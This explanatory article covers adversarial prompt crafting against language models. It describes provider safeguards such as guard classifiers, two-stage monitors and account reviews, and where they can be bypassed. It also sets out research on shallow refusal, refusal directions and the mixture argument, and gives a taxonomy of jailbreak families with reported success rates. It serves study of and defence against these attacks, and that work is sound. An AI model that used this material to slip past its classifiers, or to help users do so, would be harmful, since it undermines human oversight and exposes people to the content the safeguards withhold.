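# Adversarial Prompt Crafting Against Language Models (MITRE ATLAS AML.T0065)

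## What stands between a harmful request and a harmful answer?

Adversarial prompt crafting means writing and rewriting a prompt until a language model does something its developer tried to prevent. The prompt is everything the model responds to, including the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any web pages or files the software has fetched. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the technique as AML.T0065 in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Much of it takes no programming, since the attacker types a message, reads the reply, and types another.

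Companies that offer language models to the public write a content policy, which sets out what the model may and may not produce, and build safeguards to enforce it. They train the model to decline prohibited requests, use other models to scan the traffic, and close accounts. These safeguards never match the policy perfectly, so some prohibited answers get through. The system also refuses some legitimate requests because they look like prohibited ones, which researchers call over-refusal. A developer can nearly always reduce one error by accepting more of the other, so no provider sets everything to maximum strictness.

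### The path of a request

Suppose that someone with no connection to any laboratory opens a chatbot and asks for help in producing a toxin.

The service first assembles the prompt, beginning with the system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer or operator wrote in advance and that the user usually never sees. These might give the product's name, the tone to take and some subjects to avoid. The service then adds the conversation so far and the new message. Special markers show where each part begins and who supplied it, but the model still receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The model gives the operator's instructions more weight than the user's only if its developer trained it to.

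At this point a guard classifier, a separate model that checks the main model's input or output for prohibited content, may scan the request. The simplest arrangement has one check on the input and one on the output, which is how OpenAI describes its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0. A monitor checks all the text and images going into the tool, blocks generation if any of it violates policy, and then checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Anthropic also screens what users send to its text model Claude Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* (2026), using classifiers for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity, the development of advanced AI, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The toxin request would very likely trigger one of these classifiers. A pharmacology student's homework might also trigger one, and Anthropic concedes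 that the precautions can hinder the model when they shouldn't.

If nothing blocks the request, the model begins to generate a response. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the model repeats the calculation with the longer sequence. This process produces refusals in the same way as any other response. Many current models write a chain of thought before the visible answer, which can include reasoning about whether the policy permits the request.

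The safeguards that apply while a model is writing its answer, and afterwards, differ from company to company. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the document on tests and safeguards published with the model in September 2026, describes one such arrangement in some detail.

While Astra is generating a response, activation classifiers may be running alongside it. They analyze the numerical activity inside the network, rather than the text, to detect patterns that suggest harmful content is about to appear. When they find one, the system stops sending text to the user and a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, generation ends. Otherwise, the text resumes after a short delay. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ between networks, and it uses them only for higher-risk cases.

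A two-stage monitor covers every conversation. A fast topical classifier first checks whether a message relates to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. Most messages don't, and they get no further checks. The rest go to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, a slower model trained to place a response within a taxonomy of threats and block it if it falls in a high-risk category. The main reason for using two stages is cost, since running a reasoning model on every message would be expensive. However, if the classifier misclassifies a harmful response as unrelated to these topics, the response may never reach the safety reasoner.

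OpenAI uses the monitor to block some help that Astra's own training would allow, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, unless the user belongs to a vetted programme. The monitor covers only those two domains, so preventing a harmful answer about fraud, for example, presumably depends more on the model's own training.

Later still, when an account passes certain risk thresholds, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, apply a more restrictive setting, remove some capabilities, or ban it. Businesses that build products on the model can attach an identifier to each end user, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

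The reasoning behind this last layer is that a single bad answer is seldom enough. In biology, OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it relies on refusals, blocks and bans together to make this harder. That seems right for someone trying to grow a pathogen in a garage, but it offers less protection where one good reply is enough to do the damage. A patient attacker can also break a project into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several sessions or accounts, a possibility OpenAI includes in its threat model for cybersecurity.

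### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training is the only one of these layers inside the model, and it is the layer that crafted prompts act on most directly.

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token. At that stage, the model has no particular tendency to decline anything, and it processes a request for a dangerous procedure as text to continue, like any other. The tendency to decline comes from later training. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. If people consistently prefer a polite refusal to a working recipe, the language model becomes more likely to refuse that kind of request.

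People are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other, so developers also have a model compare answers using written principles. This gives the policy document a direct role in training, because changing the principles and rerunning the comparisons shifts the trained model's behaviour.

Developers can also train reasoning models to think about the policy before answering. OpenAI does this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes without prescribing how the model reaches them. It reports that reasoning helps its models follow specific guidelines and resist attempts to get around them. It also trains Astra on a large and varied set of examples of how the Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, applies in real situations. In principle, a model that has learned why a rule exists should cope better with requests unlike any in its training data,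 but how far this holds in practice has to be tested.

Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it on the results. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write prompts meant to get past the safeguards. Some of these attackers supply training data. OpenAI reserves at least one for testing, because a model could otherwise do well just by learning the patterns of the attackers it trained against.

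The biology training used synthetic examples, examples from real use, and mixtures of the two that started from threat scenarios. OpenAI did this work separately from the training of its classifiers, in order to "decorrelate" the safeguards. The case for having several layers depends on this. If a model and a classifier each miss one attack in a hundred and their mistakes are unrelated, about one attack in ten thousand gets past both. If they learned from the same examples and share the same blind spots, an attack that gets past one will tend to get past the other, and the second layer adds little. Separate training makes shared blind spots less likely, but it doesn't guarantee full independence between two systems that read the same text.

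Refusal can also be partial, and its threshold can vary by user. OpenAI's main measure for Astra is the rate of safe completion, which measures only whether the response and any actions stay within policy, so a model can score well by answering the harmless part of a question and leaving out the rest. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, more cautious boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers risky, and with tighter rules for users it knows or believes to be under 18.

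### One model, several sets of safeguards

Whether a model answers a question therefore depends on which product someone is using and who the provider thinks they are. Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model under two names, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations with a legitimate use in those fields can apply for Mythos. The previous release worked the same way, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls them two configurations of one model.

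OpenAI gets a similar effect with access programmes. Under Daybreak Blue, a tier for vetted security professionals, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a security flaw is real. Without that access, it completed 2.4%. Astra had the ability in both cases, and the safeguards accounted for nearly all of the difference. Vetting relaxes the safeguards but doesn't remove them. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of unrestricted cyber requests.

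It is hard to tell from outside which layer blocked a request. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found a clear example when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model, before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants with different safeguards switched on. In one task, testers requested help in evading biosecurity screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused. But an early variant with the system-level biology classifiers switched off rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested in the same condition. With the classifiers on, an ordinary user would not have seen that the model's own refusals were weak. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task.

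Anyone who claims that a model "resisted" an attack needs to note which safeguards were active. For example, OpenAI's jailbreak tests for Astra target the model without its production classifiers.

### Who is attacking whom

A jailbreak gets a model to produce or do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. MITRE's ATLAS entry *LLM Jailbreak* covers both adversarial prompts and direct changes to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. OpenAI uses "jailbreak" more narrowly, to mean the adversarial prompts themselves.

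Prompt injection makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the ones it should follow. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker enters the instructions personally, from indirect injection, where the model picks them up from another data source during normal use.

Jailbreaks and direct injections often overlap, and people often use the terms loosely, but "jailbreak" refers to a result and "injection" to a way of taking control. Someone who talks a shop's chatbot into ignoring its operator and writing limericks has carried out a direct injection but not a jailbreak, because no content policy forbids limericks. Someone who retrains a downloaded model until it stops refusing has jailbroken it without injecting anything. Both terms apply when a user overrides the system prompt to get instructions for a weapon.

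The larger difference is who gets hurt. In one threat model, the user is the attacker, trying to get content the provider wants to withhold, and any victim is someone else. In the other, the user is the victim. For example, a person might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email when one message contains text that a stranger planted to make the assistant forward private files. The user asked for nothing improper and may never learn what happened.

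Safeguards that work in one situation can be useless in the other. Forwarding a file is an ordinary task, so a classifier that looks for toxins or malware would not flag it, and banning the account would punish the wrong person. For these cases, OpenAI trains Astra to resist instructions that appear in third-party content, and gives it a confirmation policy under which it must get the user's approval before some actions, including certain purchases and messages. Another monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it has gone beyond what the user intended, such as transferring sensitive data without permission. This monitor runs while the model works, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes.

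ATLAS's entry on prompt crafting covers both situations. The user as attacker is the main concern in what follows.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access, like any user of a commercial chatbot, can only send prompts and read the responses, and so has to guess and try again. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how a change in wording would alter the probability of a compliant answer. MITRE considers automated searches for jailbreak prompts viable in both settings.

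Much of what the public knows about these attacks comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find and measure its weaknesses. Red teams can often see more of the system than a real attacker could. Four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards through an interface that showed them which stage had blocked an attempt. OpenAI calls this partial access grey-box. OpenAI's internal testers could also read the model's chain of thought and the confidential policies behind the safeguards. An ordinary user whose request fails may not know whether the model refused it or a classifier blocked it, and so has much less information to use when rewriting it.

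When anyone can download a model's weights, they can run it on their own machine without the classifiers, account reviews and vetted programmes, which all run on the provider's servers. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and it can be removed. MITRE describes attackers fine-tuning a model to reduce its refusals, and others sharing the "uncensored" results in public registries such as Hugging Face. Someone with one of these copies doesn't need a clever prompt, so prompt crafting matters most when the attacker has no access to the weights.

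## Why can rewording a request change whether a model refuses it?

An attacker without the model's weights can only change the words, either by rewriting the request or by putting other text around it. Researchers have looked for explanations of why this works in how developers train models, the first few tokens of the answer, and the network's internal activity. These explanations are mostly compatible, but none is complete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons safeguards fail under particular attacks as "insufficiently understood".

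### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Most later work starts from two ideas that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023).

One reason is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions, and decline prohibited requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a crafted prompt can make them do so. It might include an instruction that is harmless in itself, about how the reply should begin or which words it may use, but that any normal refusal would violate. Training to follow instructions makes the model more likely to obey it. Once the reply has begun agreeably, training to predict text makes the model more likely to continue, because people who start an explanation enthusiastically seldom stop to refuse.

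The second reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of material than refusal training does, including more languages, file formats and codes. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude answered none. GPT-4 answered seven (22%) when told to open its reply agreeably, and two (6%) when told to open with a neutral greeting. It answered eight (25%) when given rules that excluded the usual language of refusal, and none when those rules were reversed. So the content of the extra instructions mattered, not just their presence, although the small counts make the first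 comparison weaker than the percentages suggest.

The researchers also found evidence of mismatched generalisation when they put requests into a standard text encoding. GPT-4 answered 34% of them, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, answered 3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here because it couldn't make sense of the input, as nearly all its other replies showed.

Combining methods worked better than using one alone, reaching a 94% success rate on GPT-4, and on each model, at least one method worked for every request. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them. That training also caused some over-refusal, since the model refused a harmless control request presented in the same way. Other methods still worked on it.

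Wei and colleagues argued that larger models wouldn't solve either problem. A more capable model can handle more kinds of input, including some that refusal training might miss. Competing objectives were part of the training itself, since the recipe behind InstructGPT, an ancestor of GPT-4, penalized the model for drifting too far from the original text predictor. Their evidence for both ideas is indirect because they couldn't inspect the commercial models' training data.

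Those models are now several generations old, and developers have since added new kinds of refusal training. The two ideas have lasted better than the particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) returns to mismatched generalisation, using combinations of attacks that a model may resist individually.

Competing objectives can also be easier to see in a reasoning model, because it writes out some of the conflict. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested models on tasks that raised a concern about values, then added an instruction to leave the concern out. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, resisted the instruction on none of 100 items, although it had been among the models most likely to put the concern first without it. Its reasoning raised the forbidden concern in 83 of the 100 cases, but each time the model dropped the concern and followed the instruction.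 These were conflicts about values, and most were presumably far milder than a request for a weapon.

Other models behaved very differently on the same items. Under the researchers' steering, Anthropic's Opus refused a compromised framing and offered an alternative on 91% of the items, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 89%, and Llama on 12%. All these models may have competing objectives, but which objective prevails depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

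### The first few tokens of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour much as it was. They called this shallow safety alignment.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response to a set of 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. Gemma, Google's open model, was just as repetitive. Researchers then tested the base versions of both models, which had received no refusal training, by starting their responses with the first few words of a refusal. The base Llama model's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The models had learned from ordinary text that an apology usually leads to a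 refusal, so the opening words were usually enough to produce one.

This gives refusal training a shortcut, which a little probability makes clear. Call the request x and a harmful answer h, with first token h₁. Then:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor can stay close to 1, in which case a model that produces the first token will very likely produce the rest.

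To see whether real models had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each trained model with its base version, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. They used KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

They also wrote the start of a harmful answer and had the model continue it. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given five tokens, and 57.0% when given 40. Users of ordinary chatbots usually can't write the start of the model's reply, but they can write a prompt that makes a compliant opening more likely. Wei and colleagues did this by instructing the model how to begin its reply, so competing objectives and shallow alignment can both describe the same successful attack.

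Training could plausibly produce this weakness because it gives the model few examples of starting a harmful answer and then refusing. People who write example answers don't normally begin explaining how to commit a crime and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening to recover from.

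Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by training Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests. The attack success rates of 42.1% and 57.0% fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. This is good evidence that the depth of alignment matters, since changing the depth changed the result. On the same set of requests, the success rate of an attack using an optimised string of characters fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%, so shallow alignment was probably only part of the reason that attack worked.

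The shallow pattern results from particular training methods, and newer methods can change it, though *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) describes it as consistent across several model families. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly models suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of the answer, and the average across three models rose from 3.3 with a standard method to 9.0 with staged training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the conversation before it answers. The effect of the model's safety training is spread over that assessment and peaks near the point of decision.

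Something similar may happen in any model that reasons before answering, because its first tokens are analysis and the decision can come later. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. When Reblitz-Richardson started its reasoning with an analysis that made a benign request look suspicious, the model refused in all seven cases. When the starting analysis excused a prohibited request, the model complied in six cases out of ten, and in five out of ten in a repeat of the test. These are tiny samples from one model, but they suggest that reasoning can move the vulnerable point without removing it, so a prompt crafter may target the model's assessment of the request as well as the opening of its answer.

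A model can also carry signs of recognising harm after it has begun to comply, even though they don't stop the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers, then examined the network's state at those tokens. The longer the harmful answer had run, the more clearly the state distinguished it from a harmless one. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens.

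### Refusal as a feature inside the network

Researchers look for refusal inside a model by studying its activations, the lists of several thousand numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. Each list defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept often corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

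In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this approach on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They tested the resulting directions from different layers and positions and kept the most effective one for each model.

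Erasing the component along this direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding to it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B then replied that the information could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction can control refusal, not just correlate with it, so anyone with the weights can remove refusal with little compute.

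Arditi and colleagues tested how added text affects activity along the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. They took 128 harmful instructions and added a string of characters that an optimisation program had found to defeat refusal. Activity along the refusal direction fell to about the level for harmless instructions, while a random string of the same length had almost no effect. They also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to refusal. Attention heads are components that bring information from one token to another, and with the adversarial string present, these eight attended less to the harmful instruction and more to the string. The added text therefore interfered with a specific process inside the network, but this was one string on one very small model, and Arditi and colleagues warned that it wasn't a comprehensive explanation.

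#### One direction or several?

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later found that many directions, not just one, could control refusal. These directions form cones in activation space, with up to five dimensions in all the models tested.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions from 11 sets of requests that models might decline for different reasons, including danger, missing information and inability. Many of the directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet amplifying any of them made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and benign, and the main difference between directions was in how the model worded its refusals.

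Erasing the safety direction had a less uniform effect. It nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that called for refusal on other grounds. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also separates refusals due to lack of knowledge from refusals due to danger. It reports that amplifying the direction for either kind had a large effect in Llama models and a smaller one in Gemma models.

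Arditi and colleagues were therefore right that one direction can be enough to control safety refusals in many open models. But other directions may also control refusal, and this one may not capture everything a model uses to assess a request.

#### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in a model's activations. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and proposed that some successful attacks suppress refusal whether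 or not the signal of harm is present.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, examined how placing a harmful request inside a role-play can change whether a model refuses it. The request stays in plain view, with nothing encoded or left out. They tested four open models and wrote a benign counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and form. Role-play reduced refusal rates, which had ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% depending on the model and the set of requests, to 10.4% or less.

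The researchers then measured how strongly the models' activations distinguished harmful requests from their benign counterparts. A score of 1 meant the distinction was as strong as without the role-play. In successful attacks on three of the models, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 in the later layers at the request's tokens, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the answer began. When the models refused despite the role-play, the score just before the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. The models seem to have detected the harm while processing the request, but much less of that signal was present where the answer started.

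In the Llama and Qwen models, the role-play wasn't the only change, because the plain requests came with a short default system prompt and the role-play versions didn't. Gemma had no system prompt in either condition and showed the same pattern, which makes the result more convincing.

Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations just before the answer, without changing the prompt. Putting back the missing distinction restored refusal for every request under the best settings. They chose those settings using the same requests, so the perfect score is optimistic, but edits they chose in advance also reduced harmful compliance on new requests. The edits weren't very selective, and one increased refusals of benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

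Reblitz-Richardson studied what information refusal depends on. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training, the ability to distinguish moral from immoral content formed during pretraining. The refusal mechanism was largely new and came from later training. Reblitz-Richardson swapped internal states between the requests in 42 matched pairs and found that refusal drew on a narrow signal of harm, while the model's moral judgements drew on much more information. If this is right, a rewording that weakened the narrow signal could prevent a refusal even though the model would call the request wrong if asked. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusals drew on moral content broadly, so one account of refusal may not hold for every model family.

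Nearly all this work uses open models that are small by current standards, because researchers need the weights. It shows that rewording a request can change whether those models refuse it without changing whether they recognize it as harmful. Whether the same thing happens inside the largest commercial models is much less certain.

### The mixture argument

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, fixing particular weaknesses like those above one by one can never be enough.

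They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad component has a small weight, α. If P₋ is the probability that the bad component gives to a piece of text, and P₊ is the probability that the good component gives to it, the whole model is:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

A prompt changes the weights. Text that the bad component would be more likely to produce counts as evidence that the bad component is the one at work, and the model continues accordingly. By Bayes' rule:

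odds on the bad component after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

The first term is the prior odds and the second is the likelihood ratio of the prompt. Suppose the prior odds are one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely under the bad component as under the good one, so each sentence doubles the odds. After ten sentences the odds are about one in a thousand, and an attacker would probably see no effect. After 20 they are about even, and after 27 the bad component has more than 99% of the weight.

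More thorough training helps little in this model. At a ratio of 2 per sentence, if the developer makes the bad component a thousand times rarer, so that the prior odds are one in a billion, the attacker needs about ten more sentences. The required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so it is finite for any α above zero. Generating many responses and choosing the best-behaved one also adds only a logarithmic term. If the developer chooses from 1,000 responses, the attacker needs another ten sentences.

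A protective system prompt makes the attacker's task harder, roughly in proportion to its length. A refusal early in the conversation can also help, because it becomes part of the prompt and counts as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh it.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, using a version they had trained to behave badly to stand in for the bad component. Text from this version changed the original model's behaviour within a few sentences, about three by their fitted estimate. Each sentence apparently far more than doubled the odds. The behaviours they studied were traits such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from giving competent help with a weapon.

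They also found signs that training with human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct from good behaviour. They conjectured that this makes a model less likely to behave badly by default, but also makes each well-chosen sentence in a prompt shift it further towards bad behaviour.

#### What the proof assumes

The result depends on several assumptions, some of them strong. One can always write a distribution as a mixture, but the proof requires a bad component that stays bad after every possible prompt. It also requires the two components to remain distinguishable by at least a fixed average amount per sentence, however long the prompt is. The doubling in the worked example is the simplest case of this second assumption. If the components grow more alike as the text continues, each sentence contributes less and the simple logarithmic rule may fail.

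The proof holds only if the weights stay fixed and there is room for a prompt of the required length. It also doesn't give an attacker the prompt, because it constructs one by sampling from the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model, although the Llama experiment suggests that an imitation may be enough. "Bad" describes the score of the next sentence, so a model could produce one bad sentence and still be no use for a long technical project.

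The theorem also covers only the model. In a system with external guard classifiers, the attacker needs a prompt that shifts the odds and passes the input check, and then an answer that passes the output check. Shifting the mixture's weights doesn't disable these checks, because they aren't part of the mixture. Some prompts that shift the odds may even be easier to detect, because they contain text that a well-behaved source would rarely produce. An output classifier can block a harmful answer and return nothing, however the model came to write it. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses can't do this, because it always returns one of them.

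Classifiers also make mistakes that attackers can look for, so this doesn't prove that classifiers are safe. Wolf and colleagues gave a good reason not to rely on refusal training alone, at least if all it does is make bad behaviour rare, but they didn't show that every AI system can be jailbroken.

### When the words don't reveal the intent

Even if refusal training worked perfectly and the model made no errors, a problem would remain, because a nurse and a poisoner can use exactly the same words to ask how much of a sedative is dangerous.

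The odds formula applies here too, with people in place of components. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100,000 people who ask this question intends harm. If the poisoner and the nurse are equally likely to send a given message, its likelihood ratio is 1, and reading it more carefully leaves the odds at one in 100,000. Refusing everyone turns away 99,999 legitimate users to stop one. Refusal could be right if the answer would help someone kill thousands of people, but it would be foolish if the answer is printed on the packet. The provider has to make that choice in its content policy, since it can't be made from the message alone.

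Added context is of limited help in judging a request. A user's claim to be a nurse is some evidence, but only to the extent that poisoners are less likely to make it, and anyone can type it. But a model that ignored such claims would be much less useful to real nurses. The role-plays in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments included academic and security work, which people really do. Some rewordings *should* change the answer, and an attacker can use the same wording.

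Some models may respond to harmful intent much more than others. In small samples, Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3-7B refused only about 17% of requests with harmful intent, even at the highest level of severity, while Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten. This kind of test only measures responses to intent that is visible in the text, and a careful attacker would leave that out.

Splitting a project into separate questions makes this easier. Someone planning to rob a jeweller might ask how a certain alarm behaves in a power cut, when shops on a particular street close, and how dealers value an unset diamond. Many people ask such questions for innocent reasons, and a model that answers all of them may never break its content policy. The attacker doesn't need to suppress a refusal direction or bring out a badly behaved component, because a well-behaved model would give the same answers.

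If the attacker asks all the questions in one conversation, the earlier ones are part of the prompt and the model can take them into account. If the questions are spread across separate conversations, the provider has to rely on account reviews to connect them, and those reviews can't include questions the attacker asked another company's model.

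## What kinds of adversarial prompt are there, and how are they found?

A crafted prompt works when a safeguard relies on an assumption that the attacker can make false. For example, splitting a request for help with a robbery into innocent-looking questions defeats a safeguard that relies on a harmful project being recognizable from a single message.

MITRE lists nine common strategies for writing jailbreak prompts. The table below gives the assumption behind each, and adds very long prompts and non-text inputs.

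| Family | What the attacker does | Assumption that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction override | Claims that new instructions cancel earlier ones | The model knows whose instructions take priority |
| Persona | Gives the model a character with different rules | The model keeps its own rules while playing someone else |
| Fiction and hypotheticals | Puts prohibited content in a story or imagined case | The model will treat harmful detail in a story as harmful |
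| Separating intent from content | Asks for analysis, examples or templates that contain the prohibited material | A harmful request will reveal a harmful purpose |
| False priority | Presents compliance as necessary for a legitimate task | The content policy outranks the task |
| Multi-turn escalation | Starts with harmless requests and moves gradually towards the prohibited one | Each message can be judged separately |
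| Constrained format | Demands output in a strict form | The model always has room to refuse |
| Affirmation | Pushes the reply towards an agreeable opening | The model assesses the request before it starts to answer |
| Obfuscation and translation | Disguises, encodes or translates the request | The safeguards understand everything the model understands |
| Long context | Surrounds the request with a great deal of other text | Refusal training works at any length |
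| Images and audio | Puts the request in a picture or recording | Safeguards built for text also cover other inputs |

These families overlap, and attackers often combine them. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts similar material into seven families, one of which is persuasion. It includes appeals to evidence, authority, emotion and urgency. MITRE has no separate entry for persuasion, but a persuasive prompt could use several of MITRE's strategies.

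### Authority and identity

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) measured how well several of these families worked on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. The two Cisco security researchers used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add.

Their closest category to instruction override, direct manipulation of the model's instructions, succeeded 23.68% of the time, the highest rate for any technique in the single-prompt tests. Instruction override therefore still works on some recent models. Across all the single prompts, the success rate ranged from 2.19% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 64.91% on Amazon's Nova Micro.

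An attacker can also claim authority less directly. Giarrusso and colleagues describe prompts in which the attacker claims to be an administrator or tells the model that someone has already removed its restrictions. They also report that typing a request in capital letters can make a model more likely to comply, presumably because the capitals make the request look like a command.

Personas had the highest success rate (29.89%) of the five multi-turn strategies that Conley and Chang compared. But fixed role-play scripts, the best-known jailbreaks of 2023, now rarely work against some models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the response as harmful.

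Franco put each request into six fixed templates, including a famous role-play script, some encodings and an encyclopedia format, and made 46,956 attempts on each of two models. Opus 4.8 gave 80 harmful answers (0.17%) and Fable 5 gave 17 (0.04%). The two studies used different models and requests, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that models remain vulnerable mainly to personas that an attacker adapts to the conversation.

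### Plausible purposes

Fictional framing, requests for analysis and false priorities all give the model a plausible reason to produce prohibited material. They seem harder to defend against than fixed scripts because real novelists, researchers and security testers make similar requests.

On Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models Franco tested, 27.6% of attack attempts involving violence or gore succeeded. This figure combines results from a single persuasive rewrite and a longer automated search, and not every attack used fiction. But Franco gives a novelist's violent scene as an example of the framing Fable 5.1 tended to accept.

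The highest rate in any subcategory was 45.6%, for psychological manipulation on the same model. In some of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1, the model condemned the abuse, then listed the manipulative tactics as things to recognise. Either a counsellor or an abuser might want that list. Franco argues that these responses count as jailbreaks because they supply the information sought in the original request.

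False priorities are harder to isolate, but Opus 4.8's cybersecurity results are a fairly close example. In some of its harmful replies, the model accepted that the work was for security training or authorised testing. An automated attacker that kept rewriting its prompts succeeded on 18.5% of the cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.3% with Fable 5.

*ADVERSA* (2026) also reports cases where a false purpose worked, in a much smaller test with five conversations per model. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a request presented as network stress-testing, and an academic framing worked on both Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

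Improvement in one area may not carry over to another. Of the three models Franco tested, Fable 5 had the lowest overall attack success rate, but it did worst on misinformation, where 21.7% of attacks succeeded. It gave no harmful answers on exploit development, where attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 21.9% of the time. A developer that has trained a model to resist prompts with one kind of plausible purpose still has to test the others.

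### Conversations that escalate

In an escalating conversation, often called Crescendo, each step goes only slightly beyond what the model has already accepted. Conley and Chang measured a 20.04% success rate for this strategy, the lowest of the five multi-turn strategies they tested. Within every strategy, however, success rates varied across models by about 80 percentage points or more.

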